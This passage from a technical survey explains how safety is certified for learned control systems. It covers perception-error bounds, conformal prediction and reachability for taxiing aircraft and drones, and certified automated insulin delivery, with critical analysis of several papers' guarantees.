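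For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a different generator, a world model whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. Because these inputs have a definite meaning, unlike a GAN's extra inputs, a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The world model also matches held-out images better, with a structural similarity of 0.823 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour GAN. All but three of the unresolved colour cells have yet to be analysed. However, the result uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark, because verifiers still bound attention layers poorly.

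The only complete proof is therefore for the greyscale GAN, which scores 0.449. Faster verification does not establish how a generator relates to the camera it replaces. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the two, and their world models have been given only simulated images.

### Bounding the perception error

Another approach leaves images out of the proof. It treats the network's estimate as the true state plus an error, and works out how large the error can be before the system becomes unsafe. Researchers call this bound a perception contract, and can test a network against it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) derives contracts for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and identifies a low sun as a condition that may break them. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023)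 uses data to learn a set that contains the true value with high probability. A real quadcopter that used this set landed safely, while the baseline controller failed.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the grid-based method that finds the largest safe set. Here the controller is fixed, and the perception error joins the disturbance as an adversary:

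x′ = f(x, π(x + e), w), with each component of e within a fixed bound

At every state, the computation uses the values of e and w that reduce safety fastest. The worst error for the taxiing rule has an exact formula, so each computation takes at most two seconds.

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then tested bounds that covered more and more of them. With the original steering rule, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if every error is within the bound that covers 99.68% of those observed. When the bound is widened to cover 99.7%, the original rule fails the check but some rules with other coefficients pass, so an engineer can use the calculation to choose a better rule.

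A coverage of 99.68% leaves out about one error in 310. If the camera supplied one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error outside the bound. The proof does not cover those runs, though most would probably still be safe, because the proof assumes errors in the worst direction at every moment and a real network does not behave that way. Real errors also tend to come in groups, since glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next.

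The second test was a rover driving in the dark, whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. The calculation gave a rule for when to switch them on. It also found many unsafe states that 10,000 random runs from each grid point had missed. In a separate comparison, the unsafe sets from the star-set tool NNV were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the ratio grew with the length of the run. The grid method avoids the wrapping effect, but both vehicles have only three state variables, few enough for a grid.

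### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the error e that holds with a stated probability. The largest error in a test set is also a natural choice of bound, but on its own it comes with no such probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of conformal prediction in control.

Suppose an engineer has measured 99 errors, called calibration errors, and wants a bound that the next error will exceed with a probability of at most 5%. The engineer can use the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If every order of the 100 errors, including the next one, is equally likely, then the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. It exceeds the bound only if it has one of the five ranks from 96 to 100, so the probability is at most 5%.

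With K calibration errors and a failure probability δ, the rank to take is

(K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If this is larger than K, no finite bound exists. A 5% failure rate therefore needs at least 19 calibration errors, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest of them. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, and requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable.

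Successive images from the same run generally do not, so the engineer has to calibrate on whole runs. For a run of 20 time steps, one option is to compute a separate bound for each step from the errors at that step across all the calibration runs. The chance that at least one of the 20 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). To keep the total at or below 5%, each step may fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The rank (K + 1) × 0.9975, rounded up, is no larger than K only if K + 1 is at least 400, so the engineer needs at least 399 runs. With 399 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error seen there, so one bad image can determine it.

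Giving each run a single score, its largest error over all 20 steps, takes less data. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest score bounds the error throughout a new run with at least 95% probability. But the bound is the same at every step, so it is loose at steps where the network is usually accurate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and computes a bound for each. It splits the allowed 5% failure probability among the regions, so that blurred images at high speed do not loosen the bound at low speed.

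Geng and colleagues then use these bounds in an ordinary reachability analysis. If the perception error stays within its bounds for the whole run, the state stays within the computed sets, so the sets contain the whole trajectory with at least 95% probability. They tested this on both a simulated car with a camera and a model of a small racing car with LiDAR. In each case, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than those computed from bounds that varied with time.

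### What the 95% refers to

The 95% probability is over both the collection of the calibration data and the new run. The bound computed from one calibration set may therefore cover more or less than 95% of future runs. With 99 calibration errors from a continuous distribution, about one calibration set in 20 gives a bound that covers less than 91% of future runs.

A stricter version of the method takes a higher-ranked score to allow for an unrepresentative calibration set. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this version with 1,000 runs and a 90% target, taking the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st that the basic rule would take. With a probability of at least 95% over the random draw of calibration data, the resulting bound covers at least 90% of future runs.

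The 95% is also an average over situations. Geng and colleagues assume in their theorem that the new run's starting state and perception errors come from the same distributions as those in the calibration runs. If a tenth of the runs take place in fog, a bound that holds in every clear run but only half the foggy ones still holds in 95% of runs overall.

### When the light changes

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how lighting affects the accuracy of the full 24-layer TaxiNet. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They counted how often it gave each answer in each state and used these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the whole control loop. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from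 the centreline within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts centred and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the figure for darkness. An analysis of pooled data is valid only for that mixture of conditions. Engineers can instead analyze each condition separately if they can list the conditions in advance and collect data for each. Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the listed conditions follow one another in any order, but neither approach covers a condition missing from the list.

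### When the controller changes its own data

Exchangeability can fail even if the weather and the light stay the same, because the controller's behavior affects the data. Suppose engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths when a car drives slowly. If the car's planner uses the resulting bound to pass closer and faster, pedestrians react differently, and the calibration data no longer represent their behavior. Collecting new data changes the bound and therefore the car's plan, which changes the pedestrians' reactions again. Retuning TaxiNet's steering rule would have a similar effect, because the aircraft would visit different positions and the camera would capture different images.

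Several repairs exist, and each requires something in return:

- Adaptive methods recalibrate continually. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the guarantee then holds only on average over time, so failures could still cluster in one dangerous period.
- Weighted methods count some calibration runs more heavily to match the new conditions. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) proves that a safety guarantee survives if the weights are right. If they are wrong, coverage falls short by a bounded amount.
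- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) considers shifts that come only from the controller's own choices. Its designer knows how likely the old and new controllers are to take each action, so the weights are computable. The method limits how far the new controller may depart from a safe one, but a change in the surroundings may still require recalibration.
- Robust methods add a margin for the largest shift that could occur.

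Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a robust method. After each batch of runs they compute a conformal bound q, then choose a new safety radius r that satisfies

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|

where κ limits how much a change in the radius can alter the behaviour of the other agents, through the change it makes to the plan. In one simulation, a drone flew among five others with a 90% target. The first radius was 8 metres and q was about 1.31. With κ = 0.6, the smallest permitted radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it had fallen to about 1.02 metres. The other drones stayed within the radius of their predicted paths in more than 90% of test runs, and no run ended in a collision.

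The three rival methods had no collisions either, including one that recalibrated without any margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the change of plan, so this experiment is weak evidence that the margin is necessary. The radius is the largest of five bounds, one per drone, so the 90% guarantee holds for each drone individually but not for all five at once.

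A simulation of a car and a pedestrian gave a clearer result. With the margin, both the coverage of the pedestrian's path and the rate of safe runs stayed at the 90% target. When the planner recalibrated without a margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. However, the margin is reliable only if κ is accurate, and for real pedestrians someone would have to estimate how strongly they react.

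### When the plant is uncertain

Perception can be perfect and the plant model still wrong, as on a road with unknown friction. The robust certificates described earlier cover every value in a range. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, instead keep a probability distribution over the friction and update it as the car drives. Let Ψ be the probability, under the current distribution, that the car stays safe for a fixed number of future steps. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

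expected next Ψ ≥ Ψ − a(Ψ − (1 − ε)), with a between 0 and 1

This is a barrier condition applied to a probability. If the required level 1 − ε is 0.9, Ψ is 0.96 and a is 0.5, the expected next value of Ψ must be at least 0.93. Wang and colleagues prove that if Ψ starts above 0.9, its expected value never falls below 0.9.

The guarantee holds on average, so Ψ can be lower than 0.9 in some runs. It also covers only a limited number of steps ahead, so the risk over a long drive can be larger. Most importantly, Ψ depends on the estimated distribution. If that distribution gives almost no weight to ice, Ψ can be close to 1 even on an icy road.

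### A probability bound or a worst-case proof

The proof by Lin and colleagues covers every sequence of errors within its bound, however unlikely, but no sequence with a larger error. A conformal bound allows for larger errors in 5% of runs, without showing which runs those will be. At that rate, an aircraft that taxis ten times a day would have an error outside the bound every two days on average. Many of these errors would be harmless, but the guarantee does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

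By the rank formula, guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration runs, all exchangeable with the next one. A worst-case proof needs no more computation for a rare error than for a common one, but its error bound must be justified, and a camera's error may have no credible upper limit. The combined method of Geng and colleagues gets its error bound from data and then covers every trajectory that the bound allows. It needs no model of the camera, but its guarantee fails if the plant model is wrong or the new runs differ from the calibration runs.

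## Why can a certificate for the average user fail for one person?

A medical device's runs in use will often differ from its calibration runs, because each new patient has a different body and different habits. Engineers show that an insulin system is safe for a range of typical users, but then one person wears it for years. That person also helps operate it by deciding when to eat and when to take extra insulin.

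### How automated insulin delivery works

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor measures glucose under the skin, usually every five minutes. A controller calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues (2019) note in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems* that these devices could ease the daily work of managing diabetes, but that incorrect delivery could put a patient in a coma.

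Most systems are hybrid. The controller adjusts the background flow of insulin by itself, while the user announces meals and takes a larger dose, called a bolus, to cover them. A bolus calculator typically uses two formulas:

meal dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio

correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. Insulin on board is insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted. A dose keeps working for several hours, so a person who ignores insulin on board may take a second dose for high glucose that the first was about to lower, which clinicians call stacking.

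Two kinds of controller are common. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller calculates the dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the gap accumulated over time and the gap's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the patient to predict glucose some hours ahead, chooses the sequence of doses with the best predicted result, delivers the first dose and repeats the calculation.

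Clinicians judge the result mainly by time in range (the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and time below range. The usual targets for adults are more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

The simplest widely used model of the patient is the Bergman minimal model. In one common form it has three equations:

G′ = −(k₁ + A)G + k₁G₀ + m

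A′ = −k₂A + k₃(I − I₀)

I′ = −nI + u

G is glucose, I is insulin in the blood and A is the effect of insulin in the tissues. G₀ and I₀ are resting levels, m is glucose arriving from food, and u is insulin arriving from the pump. A dose raises I, then raises A, and then lowers G, so glucose responds late. The ratio k₃/k₂ is the insulin sensitivity, which differs between people and from day to day.

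The UVA/Padova simulator is a more detailed model with a population of virtual patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it for testing controllers before human trials, and many of the results below come from it.

### The average user in the equations

Safety proofs for such systems usually start from a plant of the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)π(x)

where f describes how the body behaves without the controller, and g describes the effect of each unit of insulin. Banerjee, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems*, object that this equation leaves out what the user does. Designers typically add the user's meals and doses afterwards, as random noise with a known distribution. That distribution describes an average user, and a certificate based on it covers people who behave accordingly. Controller settings often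 have the same origin. Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026), in *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, observe that manufacturers often tune these systems for the population and give them little ability to adapt to one patient.

Banerjee and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, write the user's input into the plant:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)(π(x) + u_ex)

Here u_ex is any insulin the user adds to the controller's dose. It excludes food, which needs its own term because it raises glucose directly.

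The user now affects the equation both by choosing u_ex as the operator and through their metabolism, which is part of the plant and determines f and g. Their choices and their metabolism can each differ from the average user's. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026) gives the example of someone who exercises hard straight after a meal. Exercise raises insulin sensitivity, so a dose taken exactly as prescribed can drive glucose dangerously low.

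A user can operate the pump differently from the average user. People eat without announcing the meal, announce a false meal to get more insulin, or change the pump's settings. Some of these actions follow a clinician's advice but still fall outside the behaviour that the safety proof assumed.

### A certified loop and a nine-unit dose

To show the problem, Banerjee and colleagues trained a neural controller and a Lyapunov-barrier function together on 20,000 points from a simulator. Without manual inputs, glucose that started between 110 and 140 mg/dL stayed there. They then simulated a meal:

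1. The user eats 100 g of carbohydrate and takes 2 units of insulin, as the bolus calculator suggests.
2. Left alone, the controller brings glucose back to its target of 120 mg/dL after about three hours.
3. Two hours after the meal, when medical guidance says that glucose should be back in range, the sensor shows more than 300.
4. The user takes a correction. With a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit, it is (300 − 120)/20 = 9 units.
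5. Glucose falls below 70.

The controller was already going to bring glucose to 120 mg/dL, so all 9 units were surplus. At 20 mg/dL per unit, 2.5 surplus units would be enough to lower glucose from 120 to 70. The controller can respond only by stopping its own delivery.

The user's formula also left out insulin on board. If 9 units from the controller were still active, the calculator would have given zero. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, a guide for clinicians, warns against this mistake because a manual correction on top of the algorithm's insulin is likely to cause hypoglycaemia (low glucose). It adds that users can avoid this by first checking what the system has delivered.

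In response to the low reading, the simulated user eats 15 g of carbohydrate, glucose rises above 180, and the user considers a further correction. Banerjee and colleagues call this cycle an interaction runaway. The clinical guidance also offers a way to avoid this rise. About 4 g of carbohydrate can be enough, because a closed loop has often delivered no insulin for some time before a low.

The example is more extreme than an ordinary meal. By clinicians' usual rules of thumb, someone whose glucose falls by 20 mg/dL per unit of insulin needs one unit for every 5 or 6 g of carbohydrate, or about 18 units for 100 g. The simulated user took only 2 units, which helps explain why glucose rose so far.

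This example is consistent with the certificate, which covered starting states between 110 and 140 with no manual input. The meal had already taken glucose out of that set, so only a weaker property remained, which Banerjee and colleagues call eventual safety. It means that the specification holds from some time onwards, but it permits any excursion before then. Each meal restarts the wait, and the patients in their data ate about 3.4 meals a day. If glucose took three hours to settle after each meal, it would be unsettled for about ten hours a day.

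### How common is the problem?

Users have good reasons to intervene. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that controllers have built-in limits on insulin delivery. During illness, after fatty meals or in puberty, those limits can leave glucose high for hours unless the user adds insulin, which risks overcorrection.

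Evidence from real users suggests that manual doses are often harmless or helpful. *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed-loop*, a retrospective study of people who used such systems, reports that those who took more of their insulin as boluses spent more time in range, with no link to time below range. But boluses include meal doses, which these systems require, so the finding is weak evidence about corrections on their own. People who dose often may also manage their diabetes more carefully.

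A design change can reduce the risk without any model of the user. The commercial system CamAPS FX has a "Boost" button that makes the algorithm deliver more insulin. The algorithm therefore has a record of the extra insulin, whereas it may have no record of a manual injection. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. Median time below range was 0.0% during Boost and 2.1% at other times. However, users started Boost at an average of 229 mg/dL, so their glucose had far to fall before it was low, and a low that began after Boost ended would not count towards the Boost figure.

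### Why a response is different from noise

Let x be the distance of glucose above the target, and suppose that the controller always gives exactly enough insulin to reach the target by the next check. With a user input w, measured by its effect on glucose, the result is

x(next) = w

If w is random, independent of x and zero on average, glucose stays on target on average, and it varies only as much as w does. Now suppose that the user also reads the sensor and takes a full correction. Then w = −x, and

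x(next) = −x

The user adds insulin exactly when the controller has already added it, so a user who starts at 300 mg/dL, which is 180 above target, would end up 180 below target, at −60. A negative glucose level is impossible, but the user would be in serious danger long before it reached zero.

Better statistics on dose sizes would not show whether a patient's doses follow high readings. Suppose an engineer moved every correction in a patient's records to a random time. The distribution of doses would be unchanged, and a noise model fitted to the original records would fit the shuffled ones equally well. But the shuffled doses would no longer follow high readings, so they would affect glucose very differently. A Lyapunov proof has the same weakness. With V = x² and x′ = −x + w, the user's input w contributes 2xw to V′. This term averages to zero if w has zero mean and is independent of x.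 But if w = 1.5x, the term is 3x², which outweighs the controller's −2x², and V rises.

This objection applies only to certificates that treat the user as random. A worst-case proof covers every input within a bound, whatever causes it, so it would cover a user who responds to the sensor. But with a bound that lets the user take 9 units of insulin at any moment, including when glucose is at 120, no controller can keep glucose above 70, because none can deliver less than zero insulin. To get a certificate, the designer must restrict which doses are possible in each situation, and that requires a model of the user.

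### Building the user into the proof

Banerjee and colleagues build such a model from the user's records and then search for a controller that is safe with it.

A Markov chain describes what the person does spontaneously, with the probability of each event depending only on the one before it. For insulin delivery, the events are small, medium and large meals, with sizes grouped separately for each patient. The transition probabilities come from counting. If a small meal followed 40 of a patient's 100 large meals, the probability of going from large to small is 0.4. The method then uses the chain to select a set of sufficiently probable events, according to a threshold p.

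A fuzzy inference system describes how much insulin the person takes, given their average glucose, insulin on board and carbohydrate eaten. It uses rules such as "if glucose is high and insulin on board is low, the dose is large", and a condition can be partly true. Suppose a glucose reading of 250 counts as high to degree 0.7 and moderate to degree 0.3, and insulin on board counts as low to degree 0.4. The rule for high glucose then applies with strength 0.4, the smaller of 0.7 and 0.4, and the rule for moderate glucose with strength 0.3. If these rules give doses of 6 and 2 units, the weighted average is (0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 2)/0.7, or about 4.3 units. Training fits the rules and degrees to the person's own doses.

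The method then needs every dose that the fuzzy model could produce. Banerjee and colleagues show that each fuzzy rule can become one mode of a hybrid system, a system that switches between different equations. They can then use the reachability tool Flow* to over-approximate the set of doses, which gives a set U_ex of possible human inputs.

Finally, a neural network learns a new controller π_NN together with a Lyapunov-barrier function V for the plant that includes the user. The condition V′ + λV < 0 now has to hold for every u_ex in U_ex. The training loss penalises violations of this condition, and it also penalises differences between π_NN and an existing controller to avoid unnecessary changes in behaviour.

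### The test on five simulated subjects

The records came from 20 patients with type 1 diabetes who used a commercial system, Tandem's Control-IQ, for 22 weeks each. On average, a patient had 522 meals with doses and 261 corrections without a meal, or about 1.7 corrections a day. On two supervised days, the patients also took hydrocortisone, a steroid that makes the body respond less to insulin.

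Banerjee and colleagues added the dose model and a method for predicting meals to the existing controller, an MPC. They simulated this combination with the Bergman model and trained π_NN on the result, which took 22 hours. They then compared π_NN with an ordinary MPC and a PID controller on five subjects in the UVA/Padova simulator.

| Controller | 70–180 mg/dL | Above 180 | Below 70 | Below 54 |
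|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 68.2% (±21.1) | 27.4% (±17.3) | 4.4% (±4.2) | 1% (±1) |
| MPC | 81.2% (±18) | 11.9% (±4.2) | 6.8% (±1.1) | 2.6% (±0.1) |
| π_NN | 81% (±12) | 16% (±7) | 3% (±2) | 0% |

Compared with MPC, the new controller cut the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL from about 98 minutes a day to 43, and eliminated time below 54. Time in range stayed the same, so time above 180 rose by about 55 minutes a day. This is a good trade-off for most patients, because a severe low is an immediate danger. The controller was trained on the simple Bergman model but also worked on a more detailed one, which is encouraging.

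Banerjee and colleagues conclude that π_NN was the only controller to meet the safety requirements. It meets the usual clinical targets, which the other two controllers miss. But their own example specifies that glucose must stay above 70, and π_NN violates this because it leaves glucose below that level for 43 minutes a day.

Five subjects are too few to establish a small difference between controllers. If the ± figures are standard deviations between subjects, the advantage over MPC is nearly four times its standard error and is probably real in this simulation, but the advantage over PID, 1.4 percentage points, is smaller than its standard error and could be chance.

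The MPC baseline also looks weak. Its simulated users spent 6.8% of the time below range, more than three times the median that Royston and colleagues found in ordinary use of a commercial closed loop. The simulated users may have behaved more riskily than real ones, or a better-tuned MPC might have done nearly as well as π_NN. π_NN also learned from a controller that had information about meals and corrections, which the ordinary MPC lacked. Without a result for an MPC that has this information but no neural certificate, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the certificate.

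### What the probability p covers

Banerjee and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if V satisfies its conditions throughout a set C of patient states, then C is forward invariant "with probability p" under π_NN. In the insulin example, p is 0.95, but the argument does not support reading this as a patient's 95% chance of staying safe.

The selection of events relies on a result from *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018). A set of events is closed if the chain never leaves it once inside. The p-domain of attraction of a closed set contains every starting event from which some policy makes the chain enter the set with probability at least p. With three meal sizes, this has no useful effect. If any size can eventually follow any other, the only closed set is all three sizes together. The chain is in that set from the start, so the p-domain of attraction is the same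 for p = 0.95 and p = 0.05.

Banerjee and colleagues also describe the selected events as those that will eventually occur with probability at least p. In the same chain, every meal size eventually occurs with probability 1, so p again does not distinguish among them. The certificate would then have to cover all three sizes, which is good for safety, but the 0.95 would be meaningless.

Another reading is that the selected events make up a share p of all meals. Suppose that a patient's meals are 50% small, 46% medium and 4% large. Small and medium meals make up 96% of the total, so a proof that has to cover 95% of meals could ignore large ones. At 3.4 meals a day, this patient eats a large meal about once a week. If meals were independent, the patient would have about a 60% chance of eating at least one large meal in any given week, and would almost certainly eat one within a year. Covering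 95% of meals therefore does not establish a 95% chance that the patient stays in C for all future time.

Banerjee and colleagues explain that a large p restricts the proof to common actions, which makes a certificate easier to find, while a small p requires safety under unusual actions too. Oddly, a designer who raised p would therefore have an easier proof and get a theorem that states a higher probability of safety.

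A later version of the work, *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers* (Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta, 2025), adds a car-braking example and rewords the result. Its theorem is that if the user's actions lie in the p-domain of attraction, the controller is safe with probability at least p. But if V is valid for every action in a set, the loop is safe with certainty for as long as the actions stay in that set. A patient needs to know how likely the actions are to stay there for a day or a year, and p does not measure this.

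### Does training establish the certificate?

The theorem assumes that V exists, and Banerjee and colleagues judge whether it does by the outcome of training. A low training loss does not prove that V exists, and they do not run a verifier on the trained network, so π_NN has only a candidate certificate.

The network makes a later proof difficult because its input is a full day of glucose and insulin values, three quantities at 288 times, or 864 numbers. Verifiers have proved such certificates for systems with only a handful of state variables. The Bergman model has just three, though, so existing tools could probably verify a V that depended only on the current state.

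The set of human inputs, U_ex, has a similar problem because the method computes it from a starting set of patient states. If those states lie between 110 and 140 mg/dL, the user sees nothing to correct, so U_ex does not include a 9-unit dose. Such a dose becomes possible only after a meal has raised glucose to 300 mg/dL. The analysis would therefore have to recompute the possible doses as glucose changes, and the possible glucose values as the doses change, rather than over-approximate the user's response only at the start.

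### How far can the user model be trusted?

Flow* over-approximates the doses that the fuzzy model can produce, but the real person may take a dose that the model would not produce. The model's root-mean-square error on held-out data was 0.45, presumably in units of insulin. That is small compared with a typical dose, but an average can hide rare large errors. The held-out fifth of one patient's records contains about 157 doses. If the model predicted all but one of these perfectly and was wrong by 5 units on the last, the root-mean-square error would be only 0.40. With a correction factor of 20, those 5 units would lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. Adding a conformal bound on the held-out errors to U_ex as a margin would account for such errors better than relying on an average.

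The Markov chain has weaker support. Banerjee and colleagues state that its simulated meal sizes matched the real distribution, with p = 0.041 (not the p in the theorem). If this comes from a standard test for a difference between distributions, a value below 0.05 is evidence that they do not match. The chain also omits meal timing, exercise, illness and alcohol, all of which change how much insulin a person needs.

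Most importantly, the records cover only how patients behaved with Control-IQ. A patient who switches to π_NN will see different glucose curves, including more time above 180, and may respond with more corrections. The same problem arose in the previous section, when pedestrians reacted to a change in the car's plan. Solving it would require data from people who use the new controller, but π_NN was tested only in simulation.

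### When the body or the pump changes

Even an accurate model of one person becomes outdated, so the group has also worked on detecting when a model no longer fits. *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) starts from a fault in an insulin cartridge that held back insulin without leaving a trace in the pump's log. The user sees only that glucose is high and takes a correction dose, or announces a meal they are not eating. When the blockage clears, the delayed insulin and the extra insulin arrive together.

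The method fits the coefficients of a linearised Bergman model to data from normal operation, then refits them periodically and raises an alarm if they have changed too much. In ten simulated blockages, half of them with a phantom meal, the deviation score was between 0.27 and 0.58, while the normal range ended at about 0.04. Glucose stayed above 70 in all ten, so a monitor that checked only for low readings would not have detected any of the blockages.

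The separation is large, but six calibration runs are too few to justify the 95% confidence level that Maity and colleagues attach to the normal range. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs under the rank formula for conformal prediction. The same six runs defined the range, so no normal runs were left for measuring false alarms.

The group's 2025 journal paper, *Towards Certified Safe Personalization*, implements this idea as AIIM, software that runs alongside an existing controller. AIIM learns a model of the individual from operating data and keeps checking whether the system still conforms to it. The paper adds personalisation to fault detection. A comparison with human-in-the-loop and self-adaptive MPC designs, in real-life and simulated settings, showed safe and improved diabetes management. The paper also extends the case studies to a hidden sensor error in an aircraft and a coding error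 in a software update for a self-driving car.

The main advance for certifying one user is that the model no longer has to stay correct for the life of the device. Like the ModelPlex monitor described earlier, a conformance check can show that a safety proof has stopped applying. It does not produce a new proof for the changed patient, and someone still has to work out what changed. This matters because two of the paper's cases, a drug that alters glucose metabolism (such as a steroid) and a blocked cartridge, can both make insulin appear less effective. A patient on steroids may need more insulin, but giving more insulin makes a blocked cartridge dangerous.

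## How else can a personalised controller be certified?

Some researchers design the original proof so that it still holds when the patient or the controller changes, which avoids the need for a new proof each time. They differ in what they fix in advance, what they allow to adapt and how much they can prove.

### Proving safety for a range of bodies

One approach is to prove that a single controller is safe for everyone whose body falls within a stated range. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) do this for an insulin pump in *Glycemic Safety Tube*. They use the Bergman model from the previous section, with glucose G, blood insulin I and insulin effect A. They assume known limits on the model's rates, how fast food adds glucose, what the pump can deliver, and the errors in estimating A and I, since no sensor measures either variable.

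The "tube" is the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, with a midpoint of 125. The controller works through three formulas:

A_target = κ₁Ψ((G − 125)/55)

I_target = κ₂Ψ((A_target − A)/ρ_A)

u = u_maxΨ((I_target − I)/ρ_I)

Ψ rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays constant outside that range. ρ_A and ρ_I are the permitted tracking errors. When glucose is 125 mg/dL or below, the controller targets zero insulin effect, and at 180 mg/dL it targets the maximum, κ₁. The controller needs no optimisation and no patient data except resting glucose, so Singh and colleagues call it model-free, although the filter that estimates A and I uses population averages.

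The proof shows that glucose cannot cross either boundary. At 180 mg/dL, insulin removes 180A mg/dL per minute, which must exceed the fastest rate at which food can add glucose. At 70 mg/dL, glucose must rise even if the patient eats nothing. In the example, resting glucose is 80 mg/dL, and the body pulls glucose towards that level at 0.028 × (80 − 70) = 0.28 mg/dL per minute. The remaining insulin effect removes 70A mg/dL per minute, so A must be below 0.004 per minute.

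This low-glucose condition is hard to meet because the insulin effect fades only at the body's own rate, 0.025A. The effect can stay within 0.004 of a falling target only if the target falls by less than 0.0001 per minute each minute. The theorem puts the same limit on increases, so the target can rise by at most 0.006 in an hour. At 180 mg/dL, that rise is enough to remove about 1 mg/dL per minute. The theorem can therefore cover only meals that enter the blood slowly enough for this gradual response.

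In simulations with the Bergman model, the controller kept glucose in the tube in all 300 three-day runs, although meals and patients' physiology varied and the controller was not told about meals. It also did so for a patient with three times the expected insulin sensitivity, whose glucose was below 70 for 35% of the time under one rival controller. An ordinary linear MPC also kept both patients in that comparison within range, but took several hundred times as long to compute each dose.

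These runs do not confirm the theorem. For the standard patient, the pump reached its maximum rate, which the third formula produces when the tracking error is at the edge of its permitted band. The theorem rules out reaching that edge, so its conditions probably did not hold in that run. The bounds on estimation error are also set at three standard deviations, so errors can exceed them. If the errors were normally distributed, about one in 370 would do so, or nearly one a day at five-minute intervals.

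Singh and colleagues also tested the controller on a simulator with 13 state variables, which their proof does not cover. Over a day with three meals, six virtual patients spent an average of 6.6% of the time, or about 95 minutes, above 180 mg/dL and no time below 70. This is good control by clinical standards, but the theorem guarantees no time above 180. Singh and colleagues say the next step is to include delays in insulin absorption and in the sensor.

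### Letting the settings adapt

Another approach keeps the controller but adjusts its settings to each patient. Kashani and colleagues adapt two settings of an existing MPC. One scales its baseline insulin, and the other determines how cautious it is about insulin stacking. At the end of each day, the software calculates a risk score that penalises low glucose, high glucose and the need for rescue carbohydrate. It then updates the settings θ:

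θ(next day) = θ − η × (estimated slope of the risk), plus a small test change

The software estimates the slope by comparing risk scores under slightly different settings. A projection step keeps θ within a permitted range.

The main assumption is contraction, which means that any two trajectories with the same inputs move closer together. Suppose two copies of a patient start the day at 100 and 250 mg/dL, then eat the same meals under the same settings. Kashani and colleagues estimate a contraction rate of 0.025 per minute from the Bergman model, so only about 1% of the difference between the two copies' states would remain after three hours. If every day has the same meals and activity, glucose settles into a daily pattern that depends only on the settings. Each choice of settings then has a definite long-run risk, which the software can try to reduce.

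Kashani and colleagues prove that the settings converge to the lowest-risk values if days repeat exactly, the software knows the true slope, the risk function is bowl-shaped and the updates are small enough. With noisy estimates and changing days, the settings converge only to a region around those values. They assume that the full closed loop is contracting and support this assumption with physiological arguments.

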